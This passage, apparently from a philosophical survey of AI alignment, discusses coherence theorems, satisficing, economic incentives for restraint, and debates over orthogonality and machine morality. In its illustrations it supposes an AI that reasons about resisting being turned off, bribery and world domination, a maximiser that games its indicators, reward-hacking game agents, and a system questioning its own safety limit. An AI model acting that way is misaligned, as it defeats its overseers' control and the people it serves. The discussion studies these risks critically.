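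Writers on AI safety have often claimed that mathematical theorems rule out such agents. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argued that none of the theorems they cite shows that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will be liable to pursue strategies worse than some available alternative. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves like a maximiser of expected utility, but not that an agent will lose anything by violating them.

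A critic tried to supply the missing theorem by combining the penny-a-trade example with a result from statistics. Thornley replied that the example only shows that preferences shouldn't run in a circle. Representing an agent as a maximiser also requires, among other things, that it prefer A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. An agent that couldn't compare A with C would fail this requirement without having circular preferences. Other readers thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since the theorems he discussed are clearly relevant to whether an agent's choices are consistent.

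Defenders of money-pump arguments can also say that the trader is only a device for exposing a conflict in the agent's preferences. The philosopher David Lewis made this point about a similar argument about bets, noting that there aren't many swindlers about and that anyone can refuse to deal with them. Circular preferences do seem to conflict, but it is harder to see a conflict in a satisficer that treats 45 and 60 kilograms as equally acceptable. In practice, designers can prevent the costly trades without turning the agent into a maximiser when the trades are simple. *On Money-Pump Arguments* notes that some proposals for AI that accepts being shut down rely on agents with incomplete preferences, so the issue matters beyond satisficing.

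### What restraint costs in competition

A limited system that is general and hard to cheat can still lose to a less limited rival. How much the limit matters depends on the task. A family that wants 40 kilograms of food loses nothing when its system stops there. A trading firm usually wants more profit, and a chess player needs to be better than the opponent. If two firms each regard "more than the other firm" as enough, they can't both be satisfied, and their aspiration levels will rise together.

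Small differences also add up. Suppose one firm's unrestrained system makes it grow by 10% a year, while another's limited system makes it grow by 8%. After 20 years, the firms are 6.7 and 4.7 times their original sizes. Now suppose the unrestrained system also has a 3% chance each year of destroying its firm. That firm has a 54% chance of lasting 20 years, and its average size, counting ruin as zero, is 3.7 times the original. A firm that wanted to maximise its average size after 20 years would choose the limited system.

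Competition may still favour unrestrained systems. If 100 firms used them, about 54 would survive, and each survivor would be larger than any restrained competitor. Investors who looked only at successful firms might conclude that restraint was a mistake. The incentive to use unrestrained systems is stronger if the damage falls mainly on outsiders, because the firm then keeps the extra growth while other people bear most of the risk.

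In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that changing the systems is not enough. They describe AI companies as locked in an arms race, rewarded for profit, speed and market dominance. They say an AI developed in an economy that pursues endless growth is likely to learn to pursue growth too. They propose drawing on post-growth economics, theories that put human well-being and environmental limits ahead of increasing GDP.

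O'Neill and colleagues use "satisficing" to mean meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without pushing any objective to an extreme. This resembles Simon's separate levels for salary, climate and prestige. O'Neill and colleagues take their thresholds from the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner edge marks the minimum people need of things such as health, education and energy, and its outer edge marks the most environmental pressure the planet can safely take. The aim is to stay between the two edges.

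O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine a paperclip catastrophe if people ask an AI to bring humanity inside the Doughnut than if they ask it to maximise GDP. That seems right, since the Doughnut has upper limits and GDP has none, but a catastrophe that is hard to imagine could still happen. A maximiser told to bring every indicator within bounds might change how people measured the indicators, or reduce the number of people with needs, so someone would still have to limit how the AI pursued the goal.

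Their proposals for changing the incentives include caps on the energy that data centres use, budgets for computing power, taxes on environmental damage, not-for-profit ownership of AI companies, and an international research body like CERN, the European physics laboratory. A cap that binds every company has an advantage over voluntary restraint because no company falls behind by obeying it. But it works only where the law applies, and although it limits how much computing a company does, it doesn't limit the goals its systems pursue.

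O'Neill and colleagues rely on argument and evidence from other areas, such as research on meeting people's needs with fewer resources. They don't test whether companies with different owners or incentives would build safer AI. Their paper is more persuasive about the problem than about the solution, since a company has little reason to choose restraint if it has to pay for it and everyone shares the benefit.

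### Müller and Cannon's objection

An adult playing chess with a young child may let the child win, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, the adult scores poorly in an environment that rewards only winning. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, take letting the child win as a sign of general intelligence, because the adult can think beyond winning and ask what the game is for.

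Their target is the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence, which they set out in two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, when each is read charitably, but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. A system needs general intelligence, the broad kind people have, to escape human control. The premise that intelligence can serve any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

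They then try to repair the argument by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If it means general intelligence, they find the second premise implausible. People can examine their goals and sometimes change them, including on moral grounds, so a system that far exceeded people in every kind of thinking should be able to do so too.

If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any person, but they don't threaten anyone, because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it needs electricity and that people might turn it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system able to reason about these things would not also examine its goals.

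They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep deciding what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. They also imagine a vastly improved Go program and list thoughts it would have, on the usual view of dangerous AI, and others it apparently wouldn't.

| Thoughts the program could have | Thoughts it apparently could not have |
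|---|---|
| I could win by bribing my opponent | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Some things are more important than my winning at Go |
| Dominating the world would help me reach my goals | World domination may cause suffering and violate rights |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal |

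Müller and Cannon think the line between the columns looks arbitrary. They accept that there may be a range of abilities between purely instrumental thinking and unlimited reflection on goals, but doubt that any point in that range is both general enough to be dangerous and narrow enough to exclude ethics. They add that a purely instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

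Their examples are less helpful than they seem, because neither person has to revise a final goal. The general gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, and the adult gives up winning because the aim was always a good afternoon. Both reconsider an instrumental goal or remember the purpose of an activity, and a system with a well-chosen final goal could do the same. The examples do show why the foot soldier's kind of intelligence would be inadequate in a general AI, since a shopping system that kept buying cups after the party was cancelled would lack an ability most people have.

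### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't think of any part of it that wouldn't serve some goal. He considers four ways a superintelligence might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to examine its goals, able to examine them but not inclined to, willing to examine them but not to change them, or willing to change them but not to act on the new ones.

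He rules out a superintelligence being unable to examine its goals, because by definition it can do any kind of thinking that people can. He also rules out its changing a goal without acting on the new one, because in AI theory a system's goal is what it acts to achieve. He regards it as an open question how often a superintelligence would examine its final goals. People do so more than other animals, which might suggest that a more intelligent being would do so even more, but he calls this a wild extrapolation. His main answer is that such a system would examine its goal and keep it, because it would judge any alternative by its existing goal.

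His answer about the Go program distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a system. A thought is weakly accessible if the system can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is true. Every thought in the table is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, but not necessarily strongly accessible, because greater intelligence can make a system less likely to accept a thought. For example, people can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but the more they know, the less likely they are to believe it.

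"Killing all humans has negative utility" may be another such thought for the program. If utility means only winning at Go, and the deaths don't change the number of wins, their utility is zero. The program would then reject the thought because it had correctly applied its own definition of utility.

Häggström's distinction answers the objection that the line between the columns is arbitrary. Thinking about bribery can change the program's estimate of its chances, but thinking about honour can't unless the program already cares about honour. However, his example works only if "utility" means the program's own utility. If the sentence means that killing everyone would be terrible for people, the program can accept it as true. It would then have all the understanding that Müller and Cannon expect of a general intelligence, but no reason to care. Häggström acknowledges that his answer fails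 if some moral truths motivate anyone who understands them.

### Accepting a moral judgement and acting on it

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines this last step. A superintelligence might give the best possible answers to moral questions, yet have making paperclips as its only final goal. Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning, so an AI's skill at moral reasoning doesn't refute the thesis.

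One reply is that people do sometimes change their final goals. Dung suggests that people's truly final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise by reflection. This seems too narrow, since people can care about art or justice for its own sake. His other answer, that people and AI systems may differ, is better, because a human example shows only that a reflective mind can change its final goals, not that every capable mind will.

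The philosopher Peter Railton proposes a more gradual connection between intelligence and morality. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other, and cites research on psychopaths among other evidence. If so, developers might find it hard to build a highly capable system without moral sensitivity. Dung answers that Railton's argument concerns ability, not motive. That answer works if "responding" means recognising what is morally relevant. If it also means being moved by it, the distinction between ability and motive doesn't settle the question, which is empirical.

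Moral internalism, part of Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order, could still supply the motive. In its strong version, a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

Dung grants the strong version and argues that it still doesn't protect people. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics gives wise advice but feels no pull to follow it. An internalist will say that the professor isn't making sincere moral judgements, but won't deny that such a person could exist. Similarly, if an AI says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

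Dung also finds some evidence in how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, they choose a reward function, and the same methods can make a system very good at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles endlessly instead of playing as intended. Their skill didn't lead them to a more sensible goal. Dung leaves open whether this would hold for systems that can do a wide range of real tasks, because learning so much might require particular kinds of reward. He also doubts that the argument extends easily to systems trained in other ways, where it is harder to say what the final goal is.

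### Building a system that reconsiders well

Designers need more than a system that can examine its goals. A shopping agent that could recognise that a party had been cancelled might still fail to look for signs of a cancellation or to act on them, and a good score on a test of moral reasoning would not reveal either failure.

A system that reconsiders its goals can also reach a terrible answer. Müller and Cannon don't advocate human extinction, but they think there are some arguments that it would be the best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might accept them. People would have little reason to welcome that result just because the system had reflected on its goals.

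A system that can redefine a problem can also question the limits that make it safe. A pantry system with this ability might decide that a 40-kilogram limit no longer serves the family's needs. It could be right, if relatives are coming to stay, or its reasoning could be biased towards buying more. Designers can let it reconsider the limit and propose a new one to the family while a mechanism outside its control enforces the old one. For example, a payment card with a £100 weekly limit would decline any spending above that amount, whatever the system concluded about its goals.
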